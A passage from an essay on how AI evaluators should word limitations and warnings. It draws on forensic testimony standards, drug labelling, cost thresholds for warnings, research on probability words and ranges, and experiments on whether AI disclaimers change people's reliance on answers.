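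After asking its critics for evidence it might have missed, PCAST (2017) reported in an addendum that many of the organisations believed a method could be validated without black-box tests, but that none named another way to do it. One committee of specialists acknowledged that the error rate for hair comparison was unknown and asked that nobody think the discipline "any less scientific" for it. The OSAC Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee's *Response to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2016) begins by introducing sixteen practitioners with "a combined 307 years" of forensic experience. That experience is a reason to consult them, but a juror can't infer from it how often the practitioners are wrong.

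### What experienced witnesses may claim

Part of the dispute was about who may testify rather than what a witness may claim. In a 2021 statement rejecting much of PCAST's report, the Department of Justice argued that experience is an "equally legitimate legal foundation" for expert testimony. The Department could cite the official commentary on the federal rule for expert witnesses, which says that experience alone may be sufficient.

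But the Department of Justice had already restricted what its own experienced witnesses could claim. Its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) lets fingerprint examiners cite the number of examinations they have done as a qualification, but not as a measure of accuracy. Examiners also may not claim a zero error rate or give a numerical probability without relevant data. An evaluator could treat the adviser the same way. Her month in the benefits office is a good reason to take her remark seriously, but it doesn't justify printing the word "often".

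The department's rules still let an examiner describe the chance that two matching prints came from different people as so small that it is "negligible", which is a claim about a rate without a number. The theory behind firearms examiners' method similarly describes the "likelihood" of another source as so remote that it is a "practical impossibility". AFTE, their professional association, has since suggested that a court may have misread "likelihood" as a statistical term, though it is hard to see how else a court would read it. When PCAST asked what "practical impossibility" meant, the FBI's laboratory replied that it was the certainty an examiner has when two marks agree sufficiently. That definition is circular, because the theory defines sufficient agreement as the point at which another source is a practical impossibility.

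In *United States v. Shipp*, a 2019 case, a federal court in New York limited a detective's testimony to what the evidence supported. The detective could testify that a gun could not be "excluded as the source" of a bullet fragment and a shell casing, but not that the gun was the source. AI evaluators should likewise use a phrase like "very rarely" only when they have the kind of data they would need to report a figure like "0.1%".

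These rules come from criminal trials, where an overconfident expert can help convict an innocent person. They mainly restrict assurances, whereas limitation statements are usually warnings. An evaluator can state that a method has no known error rate without doing a study. PCAST wanted juries to hear that ordinary proficiency tests probably make examiners look more accurate than they are, because the examiners know they are being tested. It gave no figure for this effect, but relied on research in fingerprint analysis and many other fields showing that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. An AI evaluator can give the same kind of warning, as UK AISI did about its undefended networks.

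### Drug labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a much lower standard for warnings than for claims of benefit. To sell a drug for a disease, a manufacturer generally has to show in well-controlled trials that the drug works. But the FDA's labelling rules for prescription drugs require the manufacturer to add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes it, even if nobody has definitely established the link or knows how often the hazard occurs.

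Drug labels list side effects seen in trials separately from reactions that doctors and patients report after the drug goes on sale. Manufacturers can give percentages for the trial side effects because they know how many patients took the drug. For the later reactions, labels usually explain that the reports are voluntary and come from a population of uncertain size, so the frequency of the reactions cannot always be reliably estimated. An evaluator who has recorded a dozen failures but doesn't know how many attempts they came from could use almost the same wording.

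Evaluators will find it harder to rely on case reports for AI models than for drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so reports accumulate until a pattern emerges, but an AI model may change several times a year. Reports about an earlier version may not apply to the current one, and the next version may arrive before anyone has gathered enough new reports.

### What a warning costs

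Regulators accept weaker evidence for warnings because silence can do more harm than a false alarm. How much more depends on what checking and errors cost. Suppose that checking an answer takes £2 worth of a reader's time and that an uncaught error costs £100. Readers who are warned check every answer and catch half the errors, while readers who aren't warned check nothing. The warning then saves an average of £50 per wrong answer and costs £2 per answer, so it saves money overall when more than 4% of answers are wrong. In general, this threshold is the cost of checking an answer divided by the product of the cost of an uncaught error and the share of errors that warned readers catch.

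If only a third of readers heed the warning, the savings and the costs both fall to a third, so the warning still saves money only when more than 4% of answers are wrong. That threshold rises if the errors are hard to spot. A reader who catches only one error in ten gains from the warning only when more than 20% of answers are wrong, so explaining how to check an answer can do more good than making the warning more alarming. The threshold also rises if warned readers reject good answers. If they discard one correct answer in fifty, and each loss costs £50, the warning saves money only when more than about 6% of answers are wrong.

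In the ministry's test, 17 of 100 answers were marked wrong, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 26%. The whole interval is above 4%, so the ministry should warn users, and a larger test would not change that. If the adviser had checked only the first ten answers about joint tenancies and found three wrong, the interval would be 11% to 60%. That is too wide to estimate the error rate well, but it is still entirely above 4%, so it would be enough to justify a warning. She would have to count the first ten answers she sees, not ten she remembers, because she may remember those because they were wrong.

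Measurement matters more when the error rate could be on either side of the threshold. If two answers out of 50 are wrong, the interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 13%. Over 10,000 answers, a warning would lose the ministry £15,000 if the true rate is 1% and save it £45,000 if the true rate is 13%. If the ministry considers those two rates equally likely and ignores the rates in between, it should warn now, for an average gain of £15,000. It should also be willing to pay up to £7,500 for a test that would show which rate is true, because half the time the test would let it avoid the £15,000 loss.

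The ministry needs more evidence to leave a warning out when errors are more serious. By the rule of three, about 75 answers in a row without an error would show that the error rate is probably below 4%. If an error costs £1,000, perhaps because a tenant misses the deadline to contest an eviction, the threshold for a warning drops from 4% to 0.4%, and the ministry would need about 750 error-free answers in a row. For grave errors, leaving out a warning therefore usually requires more measurement than including one. The opposite is true for trivial errors, because if an error costs £10, a warning is worthwhile only when more than 40% of the answers are wrong.

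A rate above the threshold justifies writing "Check every answer about joint tenancies", but not using the word "often", which a reader may take to mean anything from one answer in ten to nine in ten.

### A warning to health policymakers

The McMaster Health Forum, a Canadian centre that brings research evidence to health policymakers, has written a warning of this kind for people trying an early version of its AI bot, which draws on a selected collection of sources. *Confidence and caveats* asks users to "provisionally" downgrade their confidence in the bot's answers because the Forum has not yet added all the sources, is still adjusting the bot's rules and prompts, and has not fully explored how people should check the bot's work or tested a range of language models. It also warns that answers "may contain 'hallucinations'", such as fabricated sources or statements, and may include statements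 that do not match anything in the collection.

The notice's reasons for lower confidence are more helpful than the word "downgrade". The reasons are specific, can be given without an error rate, and will no longer apply when the Forum finishes the work. An official can infer from the incomplete collection that an answer may leave out relevant research, although the notice does not make this explicit. In GRADE, a common system for rating medical evidence, "downgrade" means moving down a scale with defined levels, but the notice gives no starting point or number of steps.

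The remark about hallucinations would apply to almost any language model. The Forum mentions "ongoing testing", but users cannot tell whether its staff have seen the bot invent sources or simply know that such models do. The Forum could state whether it has seen the problem, though it would be unfair to demand a hallucination rate while the pilot's prompts are still changing.

Warnings about the two kinds of error also need different amounts of evidence. An official can look up a source in a couple of minutes and will nearly always find out whether it exists. If the check costs £2, catches nine fabrications in ten and prevents a £1,000 embarrassment, it pays for itself whenever more than about one source in 450 is invented, so the Forum hardly needs a measurement to recommend it. Checking whether a statement matches the collection may take an hour. If that costs £50, catches half the errors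 and prevents the same loss, it pays for itself only when more than 10% of the statements are wrong. Officials therefore need at least a rough idea of the error rate before they spend an hour on every statement.

If the testers have seen invented sources but not counted them, the notice could read:

> Our testers have seen the bot cite sources that do not exist, but we have not counted how often. Look up every source before you use it. Our collection is incomplete, so an answer may miss relevant research.

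### Naming the basis

The rewritten notice labels each warning with its basis, and four labels cover most cases. This is a workable compromise between people who want a measured rate before giving a warning and people who want to warn early.

| Basis | What the evaluator has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Failures and the number of attempts | "After staff corrected the marking, 22 of 100 answers to staff-written questions were wrong." |
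| Observed | Recorded failures without a total | "Advisers recorded 12 wrong answers about joint tenancies. We do not know how many they saw." |
| Judged | Reasons to expect a failure | "Advisers expect more errors on claimants' own questions, because claimants leave out facts." |
| Not tested | No evidence either way | "We have not tested the assistant in Welsh." |

The labels work only if the writer applies them to each claim separately. In "The assistant often gets joint tenancies wrong", the adviser has observed the errors but nobody has tested how often they occur, so one label for the whole sentence would hide the difference in evidence.

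Readers can easily mistake the labels "measured" and "based on experience" for a ranking of quality. In forensic science, PCAST found that firearms studies in which the right gun was always among the options had understated false matches and inconclusive results by a factor of more than 100. A dozen well-documented failures would have been more useful than those measurements. Wilson and colleagues found that studies of fairness in AI hiring tools left out any estimate of variability 75% of the time. Evaluators who label a warning "measured" should therefore give the number of attempts, the type of question and the model version, and should still explain how far the method can be trusted.

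"Judged" can describe a neonatal nurse's assessment or a political forecaster's, so readers need to know who made the judgement and whether that person regularly finds out the right answer. "An adviser who checks 30 answers a week against the regulations" is more informative than "an expert".

The more serious objection is that evaluators could use the labels as an excuse never to measure anything. "Observed" is an honest description in the first month of a trial, but after two years it is a poor excuse for not having counted if a count could change the decision. If the plausible rates are all above the threshold from the cost calculation, the evaluator can leave the label as it is. If they fall on both sides, the statement should include a date by which someone will have counted.

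The count may be easy for joint tenancies. If the assistant keeps a log, the evaluator can draw 100 answers about joint tenancies at random and ask the adviser to check them against the regulations. The evaluator can then change the label from "observed" to "measured" and replace "often" with a number.

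## How non-experts read probability words, ranges and evidence ratings

Testers have to give some warnings before anyone can count failures. If the ministry has not launched its assistant, there is no log to sample, and a tester who expects trouble with joint tenancies has to put that expectation into words. Verbal probabilities, words such as "likely" used in place of a number, seem suited to this. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts use them under official definitions, and psychologists have tested how readers interpret them, though with sentences about heat waves and wars rather than AI test results.

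### Official definitions that readers do not share

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for policymakers, gives its authors seven terms for probability. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90% and "virtually certain" above 99%. "Unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" mean below 33%, 10% and 1%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%.

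In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report to 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. For each sentence, participants gave the probability they thought the panel meant, and the lowest and highest values it could have. Some participants saw only the probability words, some could also open the official table defining them whenever they liked, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each word.

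| Word | Official meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences used probability words without numbers, the median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Some of the confusion may come from double negatives in a few of the sentences, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". With numbers in the sentence, 41% of the best estimates still fell outside the official range, compared with 53% without them.

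In the ministry's eviction test, none of the 60 questions got a dangerous answer, which puts the rate at no more than about 5%. The evaluator could correctly call a dangerous answer "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale. A minister who read that phrase as the typical Illinois participant did would expect one eviction question in three to get a dangerous answer, and would probably cancel the system.

Larger studies found the same pattern. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) surveyed a nationally representative sample. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of the best estimates in that survey fell within the official range when people saw only words, 19% when they could consult the table, and 30% when the numbers were in the sentence. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu,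 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the panel's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced this error and made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters to an evaluator whose reports are translated.

The table does so little partly because people rarely open it. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the multi-country study clicked on the link about one time in eight. The official definitions also differ from ordinary usage. Budescu describes an attempt to fix this by basing new cut-off points on how American participants use the four main terms in daily life. In Australian and British samples, about 40% of answers matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That is a clear improvement, but most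 answers still didn't match.

### Putting the number beside the word

US intelligence agencies use a different scale, set out in the directive *ICD 203*. Its main terms are "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). These ranges do not overlap, whereas on the IPCC scale an event with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

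Readers who know one scale of probability words can misread a report that uses another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) compares several of these scales. "Likely" means 60–90% to NATO and 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), while the IPCC's range extends to 100%. If an assistant gets 58% of questions right, its next answer is "likely" to be correct on the American intelligence scale but not on NATO's.

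The American scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, and many serious AI failures need to be rarer than that. At 10,000 answers a year, "almost no chance" of an error means between 100 and 500 errors. For an error that costs a tenant £1,000, the warning threshold calculated earlier is 0.4%, so the ministry should warn people even when the probability of the error falls in the "almost no chance" range.

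To test the American scale, Wintle and colleagues gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each was meant to convey. The answers' average overlap with the official range was 32% for people who saw only the words, 39% for those who could click a link to the table, 40% for those who could see the numbers by hovering over the word, and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Fewer than half of the people with the link or the hover feature used it even once, although they had signed up to hear about a research project and were probably more attentive than most readers.

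Part of the remaining shortfall came from how the researchers scored the answers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, point out that a reader who took "likely" to mean 60–75% would score only 60%, even though that whole range lies inside the official 55–80%. When they rescored the same data by how much of each reader's range fell within the official one, the average rose to 51% for words alone, about 60% for the table and the mouse-over feature, and 82% for numbers in brackets. On this fairer measure, numbers in brackets still worked best, and in every format more than half of a reader's range, on average, matched the official one.

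*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 participants in which numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement between senders and receivers than words alone. Budescu and colleagues prefer the combination because some readers like words and others like numbers. That is a good reason to use both for a judgement, as in "Errors on joint tenancies are likely (55–80%)". For a measured rate, a probability word gives readers a second thing to misread. "No dangerous answers in 60 attempts, so the rate is between 0% and about 5%" doesn't need "very unlikely" as well.

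Giving both ends of the range also helps. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers came closer to the intended meaning of "likely" when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw "> 66%". Perhaps readers mistake a lower limit given alone for the estimate.

People who write reports often resist numbers because they fear that a judgement will look like a measurement. Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, note that almost all intelligence organisations adopted standardised wording after the intelligence failure before the 2003 Iraq war. But a Canadian intelligence unit tried putting numbers beside the words from 2004 to 2011. Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts objected at first but later got used to it, and that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements. The fear of false precision is reasonable, but evaluators can address it by labelling the number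 as a judgement.

### Words that sound like advice

Two phrases can lead readers to different decisions even when readers take them to mean the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. "Some possibility" draws attention to success, while "quite uncertain" draws attention to failure.

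In two experiments on forecasts, Collins and Mandel (2019, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*) found that probability words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers did the reverse. An evaluator who writes that there is "some possibility" of the assistant misleading tenants is therefore hinting that the ministry should worry. If the evaluator intends that advice, it is better to state it openly, with the threshold that justifies it.

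Readers also disagree more about what negative terms mean. In Wintle's experiment, the standard deviation of people's estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". A writer can often use "likely" instead by stating the opposite outcome, so that "The assistant is unlikely to get joint tenancies right (20–45%)" becomes "The assistant is likely to get joint tenancies wrong (55–80%)". The two sentences give the same information, but readers will probably agree more closely on what the second means.

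The description of the event needs as much care as the probability. Budescu and colleagues give the example of the panel's forecast that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation is very unlikely. Two readers can agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. "Dangerous answer" has the same problem, because a housing lawyer and a web manager may picture different mistakes. "An answer that would make a tenant miss a court deadline" leaves less room for disagreement.

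### How readers take a range

A range around a score helps readers only if they notice it and can tell whether it is wide. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with short news-style texts, in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a fifth on the BBC News website.

The first experiment had 1,122 participants, who read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On average, readers rated the figure's uncertainty 4.1 when it stood alone, 4.8 with the range and 5.8 with the sentence, although both were meant to convey the same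 uncertainty.

Readers mostly missed smaller signals of uncertainty. Figures described as "estimated" or introduced by "around" seemed no more uncertain to them than plain ones. "An estimated 83%" on the ministry's website would therefore be accurate, but few people would take it as a warning.

The width of the range had no clear effect on readers in one experiment and a strong effect in another. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, readers' ratings of its uncertainty did not change significantly, though the result was borderline. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw a five-point range beside "very likely" gave ranges of 11 points themselves, compared with 23 points for those who saw the official range.

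The two findings are compatible because readers can repeat the width of a range without knowing whether it is wide for that kind of number. Few people know how precisely a government can count the unemployed, and even fewer know what to expect from a 100-question AI test. The evaluator therefore has to explain what the width means for the decision. If the ministry requires 80% accuracy, the report could read "83% (between 74% and 89%), so this test cannot show whether the assistant meets your standard."

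Readers may also choose the part of the range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected where in a range they thought the true value was likely to be. An official who has already promised to launch the assistant may see "74% to 89%" and think of 89%. Printing the central figure as well makes it harder to focus on one end of the range.

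None of the ranges in these experiments were labelled "confidence interval", and the evidence on that label is weaker. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes a few small focus groups in which women looked at a graph of how much screening reduces breast cancer deaths. The confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups accepted it and generally wanted patients to see it. Since a plain "between 74% and 89%" gives the same figures, the technical label can go in an annex.

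### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A reader who learns that the figure of 83% could be as low as 74% should trust the figure a little less, because it is less certain than it looked. The harm would come from losing trust in the evaluator, because readers would then ignore the next report too. Evaluators who leave out caveats sometimes argue that including them would make readers stop believing the report, but this confuses trust in the figure with trust in the evaluator.

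Van der Bles and colleagues measured trust in a number and trust in its source separately. Across their four online experiments combined, adding a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03). A sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for the source. In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Those who read that the rate was 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

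Those BBC readers already trusted the statisticians, and the range was very narrow, so the result may not apply to an AI score with a wide interval. In one of the online experiments, which tested a wider range, participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, comparable to METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Trust in the figure did not fall significantly with this wording, but it did fall when the same uncertainty appeared as "±99,000" or as a range without the central figure. A later experiment on migration figures found no significant loss of trust from the ± format, so the difference between formats is not firmly established. Writing out the central figure and both ends is still the safest choice.

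The experiment on migration also tested whether admitting uncertainty is riskier when the topic is politically disputed. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the civil servants behind them less to begin with, but adding uncertainty had about the same effect on them as on everyone else.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. The study's researchers concluded that ranges may be more honest but come at "a cost of eroding public confidence". The result could have been worse than in the experiments on unemployment because the range replaced the central figure, or because the forecast concerned deaths in a pandemic.

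People also react differently to ranges. In early research on environmental health risks, summarised in the 2019 review, most participants took a range as a sign that the government was honest. In a follow-up, about a third thought it made the government look less competent, and about 40% did not think the government was telling the truth. A later analysis found that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when a minority react badly to the range.

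Trust can also change once readers learn what happened. Collins and Mandel found that when an event occurred despite a low-probability forecast, people considered forecasters who had used numbers more credible than those who had used words. If the event did not occur, people considered those who had used words more credible. The format made no difference for high-probability forecasts. An evaluator who expects some rare failures to occur has a selfish reason to write "2%" instead of "very unlikely".

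The claim that admitting uncertainty reduces trust is therefore too broad. A plain range beside the central figure reduces trust only slightly on average. The loss is mostly of trust in the number, and is partly deserved. A vague hedge, such as "could be somewhat higher or lower", reduces trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test a verbal caveat that gives a specific reason, such as UK AISI's remark about networks with no defenders, so their results leave open how readers would react to one.

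### Ratings of the evidence

A range leaves out doubts about the method, such as whether questions written by ministry staff resemble the ones claimants ask. Evaluators can convey these doubts by rating the quality of the evidence, meaning how far the method can be trusted. Doctors do this with GRADE, and intelligence analysts attach a level of confidence to their judgements.

US intelligence agencies learned that a confidence level is of little use without an explanation. According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat" their judgements. The 2007 version of *ICD 203* told analysts to explain the basis for their confidence. The directive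 also asks them to note the causes of uncertainty, such as old or missing information, and explain how these affect the analysis.

When a confidence level appears beside a probability, readers have to keep two scales apart. "A serious error is likely (low confidence)" means the evidence points to a serious error but is limited. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that an error is not very likely. The writer can prevent this by describing the evidence in a separate sentence, without a confidence rating: "We expect an error on most joint-tenancy questions. We base this on one adviser's experience over a month."

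Budescu and colleagues propose adjusting the range. When the evidence is strong and experts agree, the report could narrow "likely" from 66–100% to 80–90%, and readers in their experiment did respond to narrower ranges. This works for expert judgements, where the range can reflect all the experts' doubts. The same adjustment would mislead readers of an AI test report if they took the range for a statistical interval, which can be narrow and still wrong, as it was with the lenient grader.

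Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that it is better to pair a probability with a rating of the strength of the knowledge behind it than with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. They warn that "weak" knowledge doesn't mean a poor assessment, because a careful evaluator with little data should give that rating, and a careless one with plenty of data might not. A buyer comparing two reports could mark down the more honest evaluator for using the word. Wilson and colleagues have designed a report card for AI risks that includes such ratings, but they leave testing whether it helps its intended users to future work.

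Van der Bles and colleagues likewise left the effect of describing evidence quality to later research. They found that ranges reduced trust slightly, but that result doesn't show how readers react when a writer admits that the test itself was poor. Without a rating that readers are known to understand, the writer can state the fact that would have lowered the rating and what it means for the result: "Ministry staff wrote the questions. The range of 74% to 89% does not allow for claimants asking harder ones."

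### How far this carries over to officials

Most of these experiments used students, volunteers and members of the public, while the people who act on AI test results are ministers, regulators and buyers. A lack of objections from officials does not show that they understand the terms, because someone who thinks that "very likely" means 70% has no reason to object. Budescu calls this an "illusion of communication", in which both sides believe they have understood each other. N. H. Ravindranath, a drafting author of the IPCC's summary for policymakers, pointed to a lack of objections after the 2014 results on the panel's wording. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection".

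A CIA survey offers a rare direct comparison of how analysts and policy staff read probability words. Both groups put "almost certainly" at 90% and "unlikely" at 20%. Analysts put "probably" at 75% and policy staff at 70%. The gap was larger for "highly likely", at 90% and 80%, and for "undoubtedly", at 100% and 90%. These differences are modest. Policy staff nearly always read the words as less extreme than analysts did, much as the public does with the IPCC's reports. But the two groups' typical figures can be close even when individuals disagree widely.

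Even people who use probability words professionally do not reliably keep to the official definitions. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, studied a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and checked the results with another group in Britain. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts' own understanding of the terms did not match their profession's official scales. They add that weather forecasters are trained to link particular phrases with particular numbers, but their interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes. A minister who reads these words only occasionally is therefore unlikely to interpret them as defined.

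Officials may be better with numbers than the average participant, which should help a little. Wintle and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and agreement with the official scale. The evidence on education is mixed, since Wintle and colleagues found no reliable link but Budescu's multi-country study did. Neither study suggests that seniority would protect a reader from taking "very unlikely" to mean one in three.

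Officials also have more at stake. Budescu, Por and Broomell found that people's politics and views on climate change were associated with how they read the panel's words, whereas Wintle and colleagues found no link between politics and people's best estimates for intelligence reports. A minister who has publicly announced a project probably has stronger motives than anyone in either sample. In the climate survey, printing numbers beside the words improved understanding regardless of people's politics, so it should also help motivated officials, though nobody in these studies had a project to defend.

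The size of the effects is therefore uncertain for officials. The advice to put numbers in the sentence is better supported, because it worked in climate science and intelligence analysis, in many languages and across political views. It also applies to dates. In the CIA survey, 19% of respondents took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. A regulator who reads that AI models will be able to run a cyberattack unaided "in the next few years" may plan for 2031 when the evaluator meant 2028.

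## What warnings and disclaimers do to people's reliance on AI

People can fully understand a warning and still ignore it. The ministry's notice tells claimants to check with an adviser before they act on an answer, and it works only if some of them do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. The experiments on probability words and ranges mostly measured understanding or trust. Other researchers have measured reliance, usually by putting a warning beside an AI answer and counting how often people accept the answer.

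### Why lowering trust may not help

Appropriate reliance means using an AI output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. Suppose benefits advisers put 100 questions to the ministry's AI assistant, and it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows invented results for three groups of advisers, counting each case of appropriate reliance as a good decision.

| Warning | Right answers used (of 80) | Wrong answers used (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
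|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 74 |
| "The assistant can make mistakes" | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 56 |
| "Check every answer about joint tenancies" | 68 (85%) | 6 (30%) | 82 |

Advisers who see the general warning use six fewer wrong answers, but also 24 fewer right ones. At the costs used earlier, £100 for an uncaught error and £50 for a lost correct answer, the warning saves £600 and loses £1,200. If an error costs £1,000 instead, the warning saves £6,000 for the same £1,200 loss. In this example, lowering trust equally in all answers makes sense only when an error costs more than four times as much as a lost correct answer.

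The share of right answers that advisers used, divided by the share of wrong answers they used, shows whether they can tell the two apart. This ratio is 1 for the first two groups, so the general warning made advisers more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. It is about 2.8 for the third group because most of the errors in this invented example concern joint tenancies. If the errors were spread evenly across topics, the third warning would not help advisers spot them.

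### Disclaimers that never change

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this ratio in an experiment with 400 online workers. Participants answered two hard questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and guessed how many beans were in two jars. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had made bad about half the time, and could change their answers. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. The analysis left out cases where participants already agreed with the advice.

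On the LSAT questions, people without the reminder followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. With the reminder they followed 71% of the good advice and 44% of the bad, which raised the ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). A fixed disclaimer can apparently make people better at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because it prompts them to reread the question.

The evidence for this is thin. Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of warning on four versions of the ratio, one for the LSAT and three for the jars. If those 12 comparisons were independent and no warning had any effect, at least one would still have a p-value below 0.05 almost half the time. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars or the number of LSAT questions people got right.

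Another group saw the advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red. They followed less of the bad LSAT advice (38%) but also less of the good advice (52%), though the drop for good advice could be due to chance. This pattern is similar to the effect of the general warning in the invented table. Across all the groups, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

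Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three cases, then showed them advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Some students also saw a familiar warning, displayed prominently: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

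The title of that paper overstates its result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds that a student changed diagnosis or multiplied them by about 2.6. Students in both groups rejected the advice about 85% of the time, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so changing a diagnosis was not clearly a mistake. The trial found that the disclaimer had no detectable effect on sceptical medical students, but it can't show whether the disclaimer would help its intended audience, people who trust AI too much.

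Todkar (2026) claims in *The Transparency Trap* that disclaimers can make people more confident in AI, but the evidence is weak. The survey had 52 participants, who rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw it in bold, so it is unclear what the question measured. The paper's "transparency paradox", in which people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, comes from open-ended comments. A few people may well react like that, but the survey can't show how many, or whether they then accepted more wrong answers.

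### Doubt about a particular answer

A warning can also appear on only some answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most of the 404 participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft Copilot's output in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw first-person doubt on half of the answers ("I'm not sure, but..."), another saw impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but..."), and a third saw none.

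| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear") produced smaller changes that were not statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the result does not show that the first wording works and the second doesn't. People without any AI did at least as well as everyone else, which is less surprising given that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

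Kim and colleagues assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It still raised accuracy, mostly because people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Within the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy by about eight points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by three on questions it got right. By those figures, random doubt raises overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. For the impersonal wording, the threshold is about 43%. The ministry's assistant, with 22 wrong answers in 100, is below both thresholds.

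These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis. A comparison between groups favors the warning more, because on questions the AI answered correctly, people who saw it express some doubt did no worse than people who never saw it express any. But the ministry should not expect a nine-point gain from adding "I'm not sure" to the answers of an assistant that is usually right.

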